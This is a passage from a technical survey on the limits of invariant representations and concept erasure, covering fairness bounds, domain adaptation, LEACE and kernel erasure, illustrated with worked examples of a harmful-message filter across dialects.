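Several adaptation methods instead give the adversary the representation multiplied by the classifier's predictions, to try to align the domains class by class. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the Jensen–Shannon bound to this adversary and to any number of classes. The bound holds whenever the predictions can be computed from what the adversary receives, because matching that input across domains also matches the predictions.

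### The least that a probe can recover

The same inequality, turned round, limits how little a useful representation can reveal about A. For two groups of equal size, the best possible probe has an accuracy of ½(1 + TV(Z₀, Z₁)). *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) presents this link as a theorem about the balanced error rate, the average of the probe's error rates in the two groups. Zhao and Gordon's theorem requires the total variation to be at least the base-rate gap minus the joint error. Therefore:

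accuracy of the best probe ≥ ½ (1 + |r₁ − r₀| − (ε₀ + ε₁))

This rearranges the theorem to give the minimum leakage for any filter whose error rates are known. In the example, a perfect filter permits a 60% accurate probe. A joint error of 0.05 lowers that accuracy to 57.5%, and 0.10 lowers it to 55%. It falls to chance, 50%, only at a joint error of 0.20.

Such a probe is easy to build from the filter's verdicts. Guessing the second dialect whenever the perfect filter flags a message, and the first dialect otherwise, correctly identifies 30% of the messages in the second dialect and 90% of those in the first, for an average of 60%. An imperfect filter's verdicts also always supply a probe at least as accurate as the formula requires.

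The formula makes it easy to check an adversary. If a filter has a joint error of 0.05 on labelled data from both dialects, and its adversary predicts the dialect with 52% accuracy, the adversary has missed dialect information that remains in the representation.

*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) uses the link in the opposite direction. It shows that the lowest balanced error any adversary can achieve limits how much any decision based on Z can differ between the groups. If no probe of any kind can exceed 52% balanced accuracy, the shares flagged in the two groups differ by at most 4 percentage points, and the joint error in the example is at least 0.16.

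When the groups differ in size, the formula holds for balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy in each group. Ordinary accuracy can hide the leakage. If only 5% of messages are in the second dialect, a guesser who always names the first is right 95% of the time. Knowing the perfect filter's verdict does not improve on that, because even among flagged messages only about 14% are in the second dialect. Yet a guesser who uses the verdict can still reach a balanced accuracy of 60%.

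### When the bound is zero or adds nothing

When the base rates are equal, the gap and the bound are both zero. If a perfect filter exists, Z = Y is then both marginally invariant and free of errors. But invariance can still cause errors when the bound is zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this by returning to their sliding example, where the bound is zero and the joint error is 1. The gap is also small when harm is rare in both groups, even if one group's rate is many times the other's.

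The bound is also zero as long as Z's leakage exceeds the gap in base rates. With base rates of 30% and 10%, the theorem forces no error until the best probe's balanced accuracy falls below 60%. An engineer who starts with a representation from which a probe can identify the dialect 90% of the time may therefore be able to remove much of that information without adding error.

This threshold applies to the best possible probe, not to the adversary used in training. The adversary can be at 50% while the joint error is close to zero without contradicting the theorem, because Z still encodes the dialect in a form that the adversary cannot use.

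Noise in the task can also make the bound uninformative. Two versions of the example illustrate this, and in both, even the best filter makes mistakes.

In the first version, nothing about a message indicates harm except its dialect. The chance that a message is harmful is 10% in the first dialect and 30% in the second. The filter with the fewest errors never flags anything, and its joint error is 0.40. This filter already treats the dialects alike, so requiring invariance adds no errors.

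In the second version, every message in the first dialect has a 10% chance of being harmful. In the second dialect, a quarter of the messages have a 90% chance and the rest have a 10% chance. The best filter flags that quarter and is wrong 10% of the time in each dialect, for a joint error of 0.20. If the filter must flag the same share of messages in both dialects, the joint error is at least 0.40.

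The bound is 0.20 in both versions, but invariance adds no error in the first and 0.20 in the second. To calculate the added error on a noisy task, one has to know how the chance of harm varies among messages within each group, not just the base rates. Real tasks are often noisy enough for this to matter. In the census-income data that Zhao and Gordon used, the gap in base rates is about 0.20, and a network trained without an adversary already had a joint error of 0.275.

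### Joint error and average error

The theorem concerns the sum of the two groups' error rates, which counts each group equally. Companies usually report the average error over all messages, which weights each group by its size. If the second dialect makes up 5% of messages, a filter that flags 10% of messages in each dialect can make no errors in the first and misclassify 20% of messages in the second. Its joint error is then 0.20, but its average error is 0.01.

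*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) includes a proof that converts one kind of bound into the other. For a yes-or-no target under exact parity, the average error, which the paper calls "joint error", is at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. In the example, this minimum is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, which is exactly the filter's average error. Anyone who minimises average error under an invariance constraint therefore has a reason to put the mistakes in the smaller group.

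Invariance might at least be expected to spread the errors evenly. Zhao and Gordon prove a partial guarantee of this kind, in which the difference between the two error rates is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the noise in the two groups, meaning the error of the best classifier that each group could have for itself;
- the total variation between the groups;
- the average disagreement between those two best classifiers.

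Exact invariance makes the second quantity zero. If Z and A together determine Y, the first is also zero, but the third is at least as large as the base-rate gap, because two classifiers applied to the same distribution of Z can flag different shares only if they disagree. In the three-value representation, they disagree about the 20% of messages with value b, and the error rates can be as far apart as 0 and 0.20. Invariance guarantees nearly equal error rates only when the base rates are also nearly equal.

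In a 2022 journal version, Zhao and Gordon showed that the bound is tight. They constructed an algorithm that starts from the best unconstrained classifier for each group and returns a randomised classifier that satisfies parity with the fewest possible errors. In the dialect example, one such classifier applies the perfect filter but removes a random two thirds of its flags in the second dialect.

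The journal version also covers attributes with more than two values. The problem is then to find a single distribution of predictions that is as close as possible, in total variation, to the label distributions of all the groups. There is no general formula, but a linear program computes the answer efficiently. Simple cases can be solved by hand. For example, if three dialects have base rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the best common rate of positive predictions is 20%, and the three error rates sum to at least 0.20.

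### The region of possible representations

An error rate reflects only whether a classifier's output falls on the right side of a threshold. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* measures the same conflict in bits, plotting each representation by how much information it keeps about Y and about A. Zhao and colleagues locate two corners of the region that representations can occupy, assuming that the input determines both Y and A.

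The first corner is the best representation that reveals nothing about A. The most it can keep about Y is:

H(Y) − |r₁ − r₀| · H(A)

In the dialect example, with groups of equal size, H(Y) is 0.722 bits and H(A) is 1 bit, so an invariant representation can keep at most 0.522 bits of information about whether a message is harmful. The three-value representation reaches this limit. Values a and c determine whether a message is harmful, while the 20% of messages with value b each have a 50% chance of being harmful.

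At the second corner, Z keeps all the information about Y and leaks only the unavoidable I(A; Y), which is 0.047 bits, as the perfect filter Z = Y does. Moving from the second corner to the first removes those 0.047 bits of information about dialect but loses 0.2 bits about harm, more than four times as much.

The loss at the first corner depends on group sizes through H(A). If the second dialect makes up 5% of messages, H(A) falls to 0.286 bits and the loss to about 0.057. Zhao and colleagues explain that an encoder can then achieve invariance by making its mistakes in the smaller group, and that the loss disappears as that group's share approaches zero. The same formula applies to domain generalisation, with A as the index of the training domain. It bounds the error weighted by domain size, whereas the 2019 bound applies to an unweighted sum of errors.

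Every point on the straight line between the two corners is also possible. An engineer can toss a biased coin for each message, use one encoder or the other depending on the result, and record in Z which one it was. This gives a test for wasteful representations. Z is suboptimal if:

I(A; Z) / I(A; Y) + H(Y | Z) / (|r₁ − r₀| · H(A)) > 1

Suppose that an adversarially trained encoder keeps 0.60 bits about harm and leaks 0.03 bits about dialect. The two ratios are about 0.64 and 0.61, so their sum exceeds 1. Randomly using Z = Y for 64% of messages and the three-value representation for the rest leaks the same 0.03 bits about dialect but keeps about 0.65 bits about harm. All the quantities in the test can be estimated from data, although estimating the information in a high-dimensional Z is hard. A representation that passes might still be improvable, because for classification Zhao and colleagues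 proved only that every point up to the line is achievable and left open how far the region extends beyond it.

For numerical targets they found the exact boundary. Let ρ be the size of the correlation between Y and A, and let α be the share of A's variance that Z explains. For α between 0 and ρ², the largest share of Y's variance that Z can explain is:

(√((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + ρ√α)²

This is a factored form of their expression. It is an upper limit in general, and some representation reaches it if the underlying features are Gaussian. If A and Y have a correlation of 0.5, a Z that explains none of A's variance can explain at most 75% of Y's. The limit rises to 91% if Z may explain 5% of A's variance, and to 100% at 25%. The curve is steepest at zero leakage because the limit depends on the square root of α. Under these assumptions, an engineer who lets Z explain a small share of A's variance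 avoids most of the loss in explained Y variance that complete removal would cause.

### Matching within each class instead

The bounds apply to marginal invariance, so the main way to avoid them is to require conditional invariance instead. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the corresponding point about predictions: when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor, but requiring equal error rates does not.

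For domain adaptation, Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the condition generalized label shift. A representation satisfies it if:

P(Z | Y = y) is the same in the source and the new domain, for each y

The older assumption of label shift requires the same condition to hold for the raw input X, which is usually too strict. A rendered image of a chair and a photograph of a chair differ in almost every pixel, so the inputs in a given class never match across the two domains. An encoder might still produce similar vectors for both. If some function gives the correct label for every input in both domains, then setting Z = Y satisfies generalized label shift whatever the base rates.

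The condition also comes with a guarantee. Let B be the classifier's error rate on whichever class it handles worst in the source domain. Then:

ε_S + ε_N ≤ 2B

Under generalized label shift, the classifier's error rate on each class is the same in both domains. The overall error in a domain is an average of those rates, weighted by how common each class is there, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If a filter misses 5% of harmful messages and flags 2% of harmless ones, its joint error, the sum of its errors in the two domains, is at most 0.10 for any pair of base rates. With base rates of 30% and 10%, it is about 0.05. The company can measure B, the largest class error rate, with source labels alone.

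Checking the condition directly still requires labels from the new domain, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight each source example by the ratio of its class's frequency in the new domain to that class's frequency in the source. If 30% of source messages and 10% of new ones are harmful, each harmful source message gets a weight of ⅓ and each harmless one about 1.29. The adversary then compares the new domain with the reweighted source, so training does not push the encoder to hide the difference in base rates.

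To estimate the weights, they compare the classifier's mistakes in the source domain with its predictions in the new one. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages, wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and flags 18% of the new user's email. If a share r of that email is harmful, the filter should flag a share 0.1 + 0.8r of it. Setting this equal to 0.18 gives r = 10%. With many classes, the same calculation requires inverting a matrix of error rates. The inversion is numerically unstable, so they solve a constrained least-squares problem instead.

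The reasoning is partly circular because the estimate is correct if generalized label shift already holds, and training uses the estimate to bring that shift about. Matching the reweighted distributions is also necessary but not sufficient, unless the space of Z divides into regions, one for each class, with every example from both domains in the region of its own class. The sliding encoder doesn't meet this condition. The base rates in that example are equal, so every weight is 1 and the reweighted distributions match perfectly, but the classes have swapped places. Reweighting removes the error that the base-rate gap forces, but it doesn't solve the problem described in the previous section.

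Conditional invariance leaves A partly recoverable through Y. Since the groups' distributions of Z then differ by the base-rate gap times the difference between the classes:

TV(Z₀, Z₁) = |r₁ − r₀| · TV(P(Z | Y = 1), P(Z | Y = 0))

The second factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 when Z separates the classes perfectly. A probe's balanced accuracy can therefore reach, but not exceed, ½(1 + |r₁ − r₀|). This is also the minimum leakage for a perfect filter, so conditional invariance removes as much as possible without causing errors. In the dialect example, the probe is 60% accurate, which may be acceptable.

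The remainder is much larger when the attribute and the target are strongly related. In the chest radiographs that He and colleagues studied, the rate of collapsed lungs differs by 0.77 between images with and without a chest tube. A perfect classifier of collapsed lungs then lets a probe detect the tube with a balanced accuracy of 88.5%, while marginal invariance would force a joint error of at least 0.77. A designer can accept the probe's accuracy if the goal is a classifier that doesn't rely on the tube, but not if the tube must stay secret.

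Conditional invariance also creates a conflict when the classifier is imperfect. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* cites a 2017 theorem by Chouldechova showing that, when base rates differ, no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can have both the same error rates within each class and equally reliable predictions in the two groups. A filter that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both dialects has equal error rates. But a message it flags is harmful 79% of the time in the second dialect and only 50% of the time in the first.

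### Invariance over more and more domains

Domain generalisation requires invariance across several training domains at once, and each new domain adds constraints. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, analysed the effect on conditional invariance. Their objective rewards information about Y in Z and subtracts a penalty for every pair of domains that Z can distinguish among inputs with the same Y:

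I(Z; Y) − λ · (sum over pairs of domains i, j of I(Z; D | Y, D is i or j))

Here D is the domain. No penalty can be negative, so adding a domain cannot raise the objective for any encoder or the best achievable value. If the best encoder for each set of domains satisfies conditional invariance exactly, all the penalties are zero and the objective equals I(Z; Y). The task information that the best representation retains then cannot increase as domains are added.

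If one rule gives the correct Y for every input in every domain, Z = Y is conditionally invariant over any number of domains and loses no accuracy. Accuracy is lost when the encoder has to predict Y from imperfect clues that are reliable in some domains and not in others. The encoder has to discard a clue that works in five domains if it behaves differently in a sixth.

Discarding information does not always lower accuracy in an unseen domain, since the discarded clue might have been misleading there. Nguyen and colleagues report that, with a fixed training budget, accuracy in the unseen domain first rose and then declined as they added training domains. They attribute the rise to the loss of misleading clues and the decline to the loss of useful ones, although adding domains under a fixed budget also leaves less training for each one. Their method requires invariance only within subsets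 of domains. It trains several small networks, each aligned across the domains it serves, and a router that weights their contributions to each prediction.

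## How much can be kept when an attribute is erased

The bounds on invariance above assume a chosen target Y, but concept erasure often starts without one. For example, a company that sells text representations may want to remove the writer's gender from them before it knows what its customers will predict. The eraser should remove the attribute A and keep as much of everything else as possible. Let X be what the eraser receives, usually a finished representation from a language model, and let Z be what it returns.

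### The most that can survive

The mutual information I(Z; X) measures how much Z retains about X. If Z is independent of A, two lines give an upper limit:

I(Z; X) ≤ I(Z; X, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

= 0 + H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A) ≤ H(X | A)

The first line holds because X and A together contain at least as much information about Z as X does alone. The second line uses the independence of Z and A, then drops a nonnegative entropy term. A perfect eraser can therefore keep no more information about X than the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) prove this bound in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* and ask which erasers reach it.

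Suppose X is a sequence of three fair coin tosses and A is the first toss. The eight possible sequences are equally likely, so X has an entropy of 3 bits. Knowing A leaves four equally likely sequences, so H(X | A) is 2 bits, and an eraser that removes A can keep at most 2 of the 3 bits. An eraser that returns the second and third tosses reaches this limit.

The unavoidable loss is I(A; X), which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no attribute. This is small compared with the information in a representation of a whole message, but it can include everything needed to predict Y. If Y equals A, then I(Z; Y) = I(Z; A) = 0, so no classifier on Z can predict Y better than a constant guess. When Y and A are only correlated, as in the dialect example, the loss of information about Y is partial.

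An eraser can reach the limit and still lose a target Y that is independent of A. For example, Y could be the second toss, which is independent of the first.

| Representation Z | Bits about X | Bits about A | Bits about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tosses | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The second and third tosses | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the first two tosses match, and the third toss | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a match is equally likely whether the second toss was heads or tails, so Z alone doesn't help predict Y. Someone who also knew A could work out the second toss from Z, and the 2 bits include that information. An eraser designed without a specific task in mind can therefore be optimal by this measure but useless to a particular user.

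### The erasure funnel

Some applications can tolerate a little leakage in exchange for a richer Z. Let ε(u) be the smallest I(Z; A) among all representations that retain at least u bits about X. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call this function the erasure funnel, and take two bounds on it from a 2017 paper by Calmon and colleagues:

max{0, u − H(X | A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A; X) / H(X)

The left side follows from the derivation above if we keep I(Z; A) instead of setting it to zero. The right side comes from a crude eraser that returns X unchanged with probability u / H(X) and a blank otherwise. It therefore retains u bits on average and leaks a fraction u / H(X) of I(A; X).

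The right side is the leakage of one particular eraser, so it is an upper bound on the minimum leakage. The paper's text nevertheless treats it as the minimum. For the three coin tosses, that would mean any eraser that retains 2 bits leaks at least two thirds of a bit, but returning only the last two tosses leaks nothing. At 2.5 bits the formula gives 0.83 bits of leakage, but an eraser that tosses its own fair coin to decide whether to return all three tosses or only the last two leaks 0.5. The minimum in this example is the left side at every u, so an engineer who mistook the upper bound for the minimum would accept up to two thirds of a bit of avoidable leakage.

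### Perfect erasure functions

To find erasers that reach H(X | A), Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that X, Z and A each have finitely many possible values, that there are more possible inputs than groups, and that the eraser sees X but not A. They also assume that the groups have disjoint supports, so no input can occur in more than one group and X reveals A exactly.

Disjoint supports are plausible for a list of words sorted into male-associated and female-associated ones. They are less plausible for dialect, because speakers of either dialect could write a short message such as "thanks". The limit H(X | A) holds without the assumption, but may then be unachievable. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and A agrees with it 90% of the time. H(X | A) is about 0.47 bits, but any Z that depends on X at all also depends on A, so a perfect eraser has to discard all information about X.

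In the simplest case, the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, with the same list of probabilities attached to different inputs. A perfect erasure function matches each input in one group with an equally likely input in the other and returns the same Z for both. Z and A together determine X, so the function reaches the limit.

When all inputs are equally likely, every matching meets the criterion equally well, and the paper suggests that a random one will do. The risk is that matchings can differ in how much other information they keep. In the coin-toss example, there are 24 ways to match the four sequences that begin with heads to the four that begin with tails. Four of them preserve the second toss completely, four lose it completely, and the other 16 keep half a bit of it.

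When the groups' distributions are not permutations of each other, the method has to use randomness. It fixes a common distribution Q for Z, and for each group it looks for the joint distribution of X and Z with the lowest entropy, which ties Z to X as closely as Q allows. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of it. The method tries each group's own distribution as Q, as well as one found by an automated search.

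The paper states that the limit H(X | A) is unattainable in this case. That is true of deterministic erasers but not of random ones. Take two groups of equal size with two messages each. The messages have probabilities ½ and ½ in the first group, and ¼ and ¾ in the second, so H(X | A) is about 0.91 bits. A deterministic eraser can achieve independence only by returning a constant. Using the first group's distribution as Q retains about 0.66 bits. A Z with three values retains the full 0.91:

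1. Lay each group's messages end to end along a line of length 1, giving each message a stretch as long as its probability.
2. Mark the boundaries from both groups on the same line. They fall at ½ and ¼, and cut it into pieces of length ¼, ¼ and ½.
3. For each message, pick a random point in its stretch and return the piece that contains the point.

Each piece has the same probability in both groups, so Z is independent of A, and the piece and the group together identify the message. The construction works for any finite groups with disjoint supports. An eraser that sometimes returns X unchanged instead of the piece, as in the coin example, can reach the lower edge of the funnel at every u. So under the paper's assumptions, the minimum leakage is exactly max{0, u − H(X | A)}.

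Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested their functions on artificial data, with two groups of points in three dimensions and 10,000 samples from each. When the groups had equal distributions, the functions retained the theoretical maximum amount of information and leaked nothing about the attribute. Linear erasers, including LEACE, also retained a lot of information, but much of the attribute leaked through. Two earlier nonlinear erasers removed the attribute but lost a lot of other information. With unequal distributions, the new functions still erased the attribute perfectly but retained less than H(X | A).

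Real representations fit the theory less well. The team also erased religion from representations of online comments, each a vector of 3,072 numbers. Almost no two comments share a vector, so the team had to estimate the distributions that the method needs. The erased vectors leaked less about religion than those from competing methods, and retained about as much information as those from the nonlinear ones. A toxicity model trained on the erased vectors gave more similar scores across religions, with slightly more error. The team measured leakage by how much a trained network recovered, so the true leakage may be higher.

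### Reconstruction and independence together

Matching distributions input by input is impractical for large representations. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham give two conditions to train a neural network towards instead. They assume that X = f(U, A), where U is the rest of X's content and is independent of A, and that f never produces the same X from two different pairs (U, A). An encoder computes Z from X, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct X from Z and A. Since the decoder receives A separately, Z does not need to contain A for the reconstruction to be good.

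Their theorem says that if the decoder reconstructs X exactly and Z is independent of A, then:

I(Z; X) = H(X | A) = H(U)

Because Z depends only on X, the first inequality in the derivation of the limit becomes an equality, and I(Z; X) = H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A). Exact reconstruction makes the last term zero. Once A is fixed, X and U determine each other, and U has the same entropy in every group, so H(X | A) = H(U). Therefore I(Z; X) = H(U), which is the most information about X that any representation independent of A can retain.

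Training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between Z and A. HSIC measures dependence and, with suitable kernels, is zero only if the two variables are independent, so the method needs no adversary. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* also uses HSIC to encourage retention, by rewarding a high value between X and Z. Simai and colleagues object that rescaling Z changes its HSIC with X but not the information Z carries, so a higher value does not necessarily mean that Z retains more of X.

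The theorem describes a representation that meets both conditions, but does not guarantee that training will find one. A weaker guarantee holds when reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose the mean squared error of reconstruction is at most e and, for a fixed A, a change in X shifts the inferred U by at most L times as much. Then one can recover U from Z and A with a mean squared error of at most L²e. This bound concerns only retention, since an encoder that returns X unchanged has no reconstruction error and removes nothing.

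The guarantee of perfect erasure without loss fails when U is not independent of A. If harm is part of U and is more common in one dialect, then U helps to predict the dialect, and no Z can preserve all of U while hiding A. The two terms of the objective then conflict, and λ determines how much of each the encoder sacrifices. The independence assumption plays the same role as the permutation condition. For each value of A, X is a relabelled copy of U, so if U has the same distribution in every group, the groups' distributions of X must be permutations of each other. In the example with four messages they are not, and no deterministic encoder can satisfy both conditions.

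Simai and colleagues simulated gradual violations of the assumption. U had three independent coordinates, and A, which had four values, depended on the first coordinate with a strength that they varied from none to complete. At every strength, a nonlinear probe on Z predicted A with close to 25% accuracy, the level expected from guessing. Z kept the two unrelated coordinates almost perfectly. It lost more of the first coordinate as the dependence grew, but kept most of it up to a strength of about one half. The simulation made it easy to limit the loss to content entangled with A, because only one coordinate was entangled.

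Even when U is independent of A, Z may not preserve U in a usable form. In the third row of the coin table, Z records whether the two tosses match. This satisfies both conditions of the theorem, because a decoder that knows the first toss can recover the second from Z, but Z alone gives no information about the second toss. Simai and colleagues exclude such cases only for their result on steering, by assuming that no relabelling of the values of U leaves its distribution unchanged. Fair coins violate this assumption, since swapping heads and tails leaves the distribution the same. Where the assumption holds, Z is a one-to-one function of U, the same function for every value of A, and giving the decoder a different A yields a correctly steered representation.

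### Equal means and a probe that defeats them

Guarding against linear classifiers requires much less than making Z independent of A. *LEACE* proves that it is enough for the groups to have the same mean or, equivalently, for every coordinate of Z to have zero covariance with A. Equal means are also necessary. If the means differ, a classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess by adding a small weight along the difference.

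A two-dimensional example shows how much information about group membership LEACE can leave behind. The first group consists of the points (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the second of (1, −3) and (1, 3), all equally likely. The group means differ only in the first coordinate, which LEACE sets to zero. Both groups then have their mean at the origin, so linear guardedness holds exactly. But a probe that squares the second coordinate gets 1 for every point in the first group and 9 for every point in the second, so it always identifies the group correctly.

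A linear filter with a threshold can also treat the groups differently. For example, if it flags every point whose second coordinate exceeds 2, it flags half of the second group and none of the first. LEACE equalizes the average score of any linear classifier across groups, but not the share of scores above a threshold.

Many linear erasers satisfy the theorem, and LEACE is the one that changes X least. For two groups whose means differ by δ, with μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of X (assumed invertible), its formula reduces to:

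Z = X − s(X) · δ, where s(X) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Every point moves along δ, and s(X) determines how far. An orthogonal projection leaves out Σ⁻¹ and so ignores correlations between coordinates. Suppose X has two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the group means differ only in the first. Orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second coordinate, 0.8 times that coordinate, which gives a mean squared change of 0.36.

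### Keeping the directions a task uses

The two erased versions contain the same information, because one can compute either from the second coordinate. With enough data, a classifier retrained on Z does equally well on both. The smaller edit matters when the erased vectors go into frozen layers.

Belrose and colleagues tested this case by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of a language model. They compared LEACE with SAL, an orthogonal projection that Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. When they erased the same number of random directions, the loss stayed at 0.69. Predicting tokens from their frequency alone gives a loss of 2.90, so the model did worse after SAL than a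 predictor that ignores context. Had the team used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

If an existing classifier predicts Y from the score w·X, LEACE changes that score by −s(X) times w·δ. When w·δ is zero, both groups have the same average score, and erasure changes no scores. If Y is more common in one group and the score tracks Y, then w·δ is not zero, and no linear eraser can preserve all the scores because it has to make the two group averages equal.

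A linear eraser must map δ to zero, but it can map other directions anywhere. It can therefore keep every coordinate's covariance with Y unchanged, unless the vector of these covariances is parallel to δ, as it is when Y equals A. Preserving the covariances usually requires a larger edit than LEACE makes. It also doesn't guarantee that accuracy is preserved, because a score with equal group means cannot match Y exactly when Y's base rates differ between groups.

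In practice, erasing an attribute can reduce accuracy on another task only slightly. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies, and a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also compared, for each profession, the share of men and of women whom the classifier identified correctly. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

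When they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE equalises the group means over all biographies, but not within each profession. Because the gender balance differs between professions, the result of He and colleagues implies that equalising the means overall conflicts with equalising them within each profession wherever there is a linear task signal. A refitted classifier can use the differences that remain within professions.

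### Why one kernel does not protect against another

Kernel methods extend linear erasure to curved patterns. A kernel measures the similarity between two vectors as their dot product after a fixed transformation into a longer list of features. A quadratic kernel, for example, adds the squares and products of the coordinates. An eraser can then apply a linear method to the features, and a quadratic eraser would detect the difference between 1 and 9 in the example above.

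Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. In the feature space, they trained a projection to hide gender from a classifier that was trained to predict it. A neural network then mapped the result back to an ordinary vector. The data were GloVe word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words. Before erasure, every kernel classifier predicted gender from these embeddings with over 99% accuracy.

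| Kernel used for erasure | Accuracy of a probe with the same kernel and settings | Accuracy of a small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 97% |

No choice of kernel hindered the small network, which had a single hidden layer. Erasure with a polynomial kernel did not protect even against a polynomial probe with different settings, which was 98% accurate. Combining several kernels did not help either.

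Each kernel, at each setting, defines its own features, and two groups with equal means on one set of features can have different means on another. Suppose one group takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, while the other is 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so an eraser with a quadratic kernel has nothing to remove. But x²(2 − x²) is 1 for every member of the first group and 0 for every member of the second, so a probe that uses fourth powers can always identify the group correctly.

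The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, and it would avoid this problem if all their means were equal, because the two distributions would then have to be identical. But the method approximates the kernel with 1,024 features and removes only one direction among them, and the network that maps the result back to ordinary vectors is also approximate. The 69% in the table shows that the means were not fully equal even for the kernel used in the erasure.

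Shao and colleagues report a similar pattern for SAL and its kernel version. On GloVe embeddings, removing two directions cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after 30 directions were removed. The kernel version reduced the accuracy of quadratic and Gaussian classifiers to about chance when it used the same kernel as the classifier. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of erasure removes information only with respect to a specific class of classifiers.

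Erasure can change other measurements even when a probe can still recover the attribute. In the experiment of Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, the score on a standard test of how strongly male and female names associate with science and art fell from 1.56 to about 0.74. The drop was nearly the same for every kernel, including the linear one. This test alone would not have revealed the probe's 97% accuracy.

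Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no feasible method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, X contains A in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find what it should remove. The conjecture is compatible with the theorems above because it concerns how hard it is to find a good eraser, while the theorems cover only what such an eraser would retain. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, still describe the general problem as largely open. They use a projection, learned to make the groups' distributions match, because more flexible erasers may damage unrelated information.

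### Classifiers with more than two answers

Engineers often erase an attribute from the last layer of a model and then apply a linear classifier. In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues examined the assumption that a linear layer cannot recover what no linear probe can find. Log-linear guardedness is protection against classifiers that turn linear scores into probabilities.

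The argument holds for the scores, whose group means stay equal, but not for the classifier's final answer, because picking the highest score is not a linear step. This is how the four-way classifier in the earlier quadrant example reveals A. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example to any space that straight boundaries divide into regions whose points all share a value of A. If the classifier has one answer for each region, its predictions reveal A almost completely.

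The positive result for two answers covers only classifiers whose output takes one of two fixed probabilities, such as 0.51 and 0.49. If no such classifier can gain more than a small amount of information about A from Z, neither can one that uses only the yes-or-no prediction. LEACE does not guarantee this premise. After erasure in the two-dimensional example, the rule "second coordinate above 2" still identifies the group for three out of four points, so a classifier limited to two probabilities beats a constant guess.

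A small gain in information can also come with a large gain in accuracy. If a classifier always gives the correct group a probability of 0.51, its loss is only 0.03 bits below that of a coin toss, yet its best guess is always right. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore add a version based on accuracy. For two groups of equal size, the earlier link between a probe's accuracy and the difference in flagged shares also holds when both the probe and the filter are linear. If no linear probe exceeds 52% accuracy, no yes-or-no linear filter can flag shares of the two groups that differ by more than 4 percentage points.

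The experiments used BERT representations of biographies, after a linear method had reduced the accuracy of log-linear probes for gender to within 2 percentage points of always guessing the majority. Classifiers that distinguished two professions leaked little about gender. But linear classifiers with only four to eight possible outputs, trained to encode gender in their choice of output, revealed it perfectly. These classifiers no longer predicted professions, so an ordinary profession classifier may leak much less. A language model's final layer has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, so linear guardedness in the layer before it does not guarantee that the generated text conceals the attribute.

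## Experiments that measure the trade-off between invariance and accuracy

The theorems limit what any encoder or eraser can achieve, but trained networks may fall well short of those limits. To measure how trained networks perform, researchers remove an attribute in steps and record the accuracy on Y at each step. Accuracy can fall because the base-rate gap makes some loss unavoidable, or because the training method discarded information about Y that it could have kept. The two causes look the same on a graph, so the measurements are most useful when researchers can also calculate the smallest possible loss.

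### Digits: accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues tested their lower bound on error with three collections of digit images: MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They trained a small network with a gradient reversal layer on four pairs of collections, using labels from only one collection in each pair. In all four, accuracy on the other collection rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the labeled training data kept increasing. They attribute the decline to the different digit frequencies in the collections. When these frequencies differ, the lower bound on error rises as the adversary makes the representations more alike.

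This test is indirect because they varied the length of training rather than the penalty weight. Longer training also fits the network more closely to the source images, which can reduce accuracy on other images even without an adversary.

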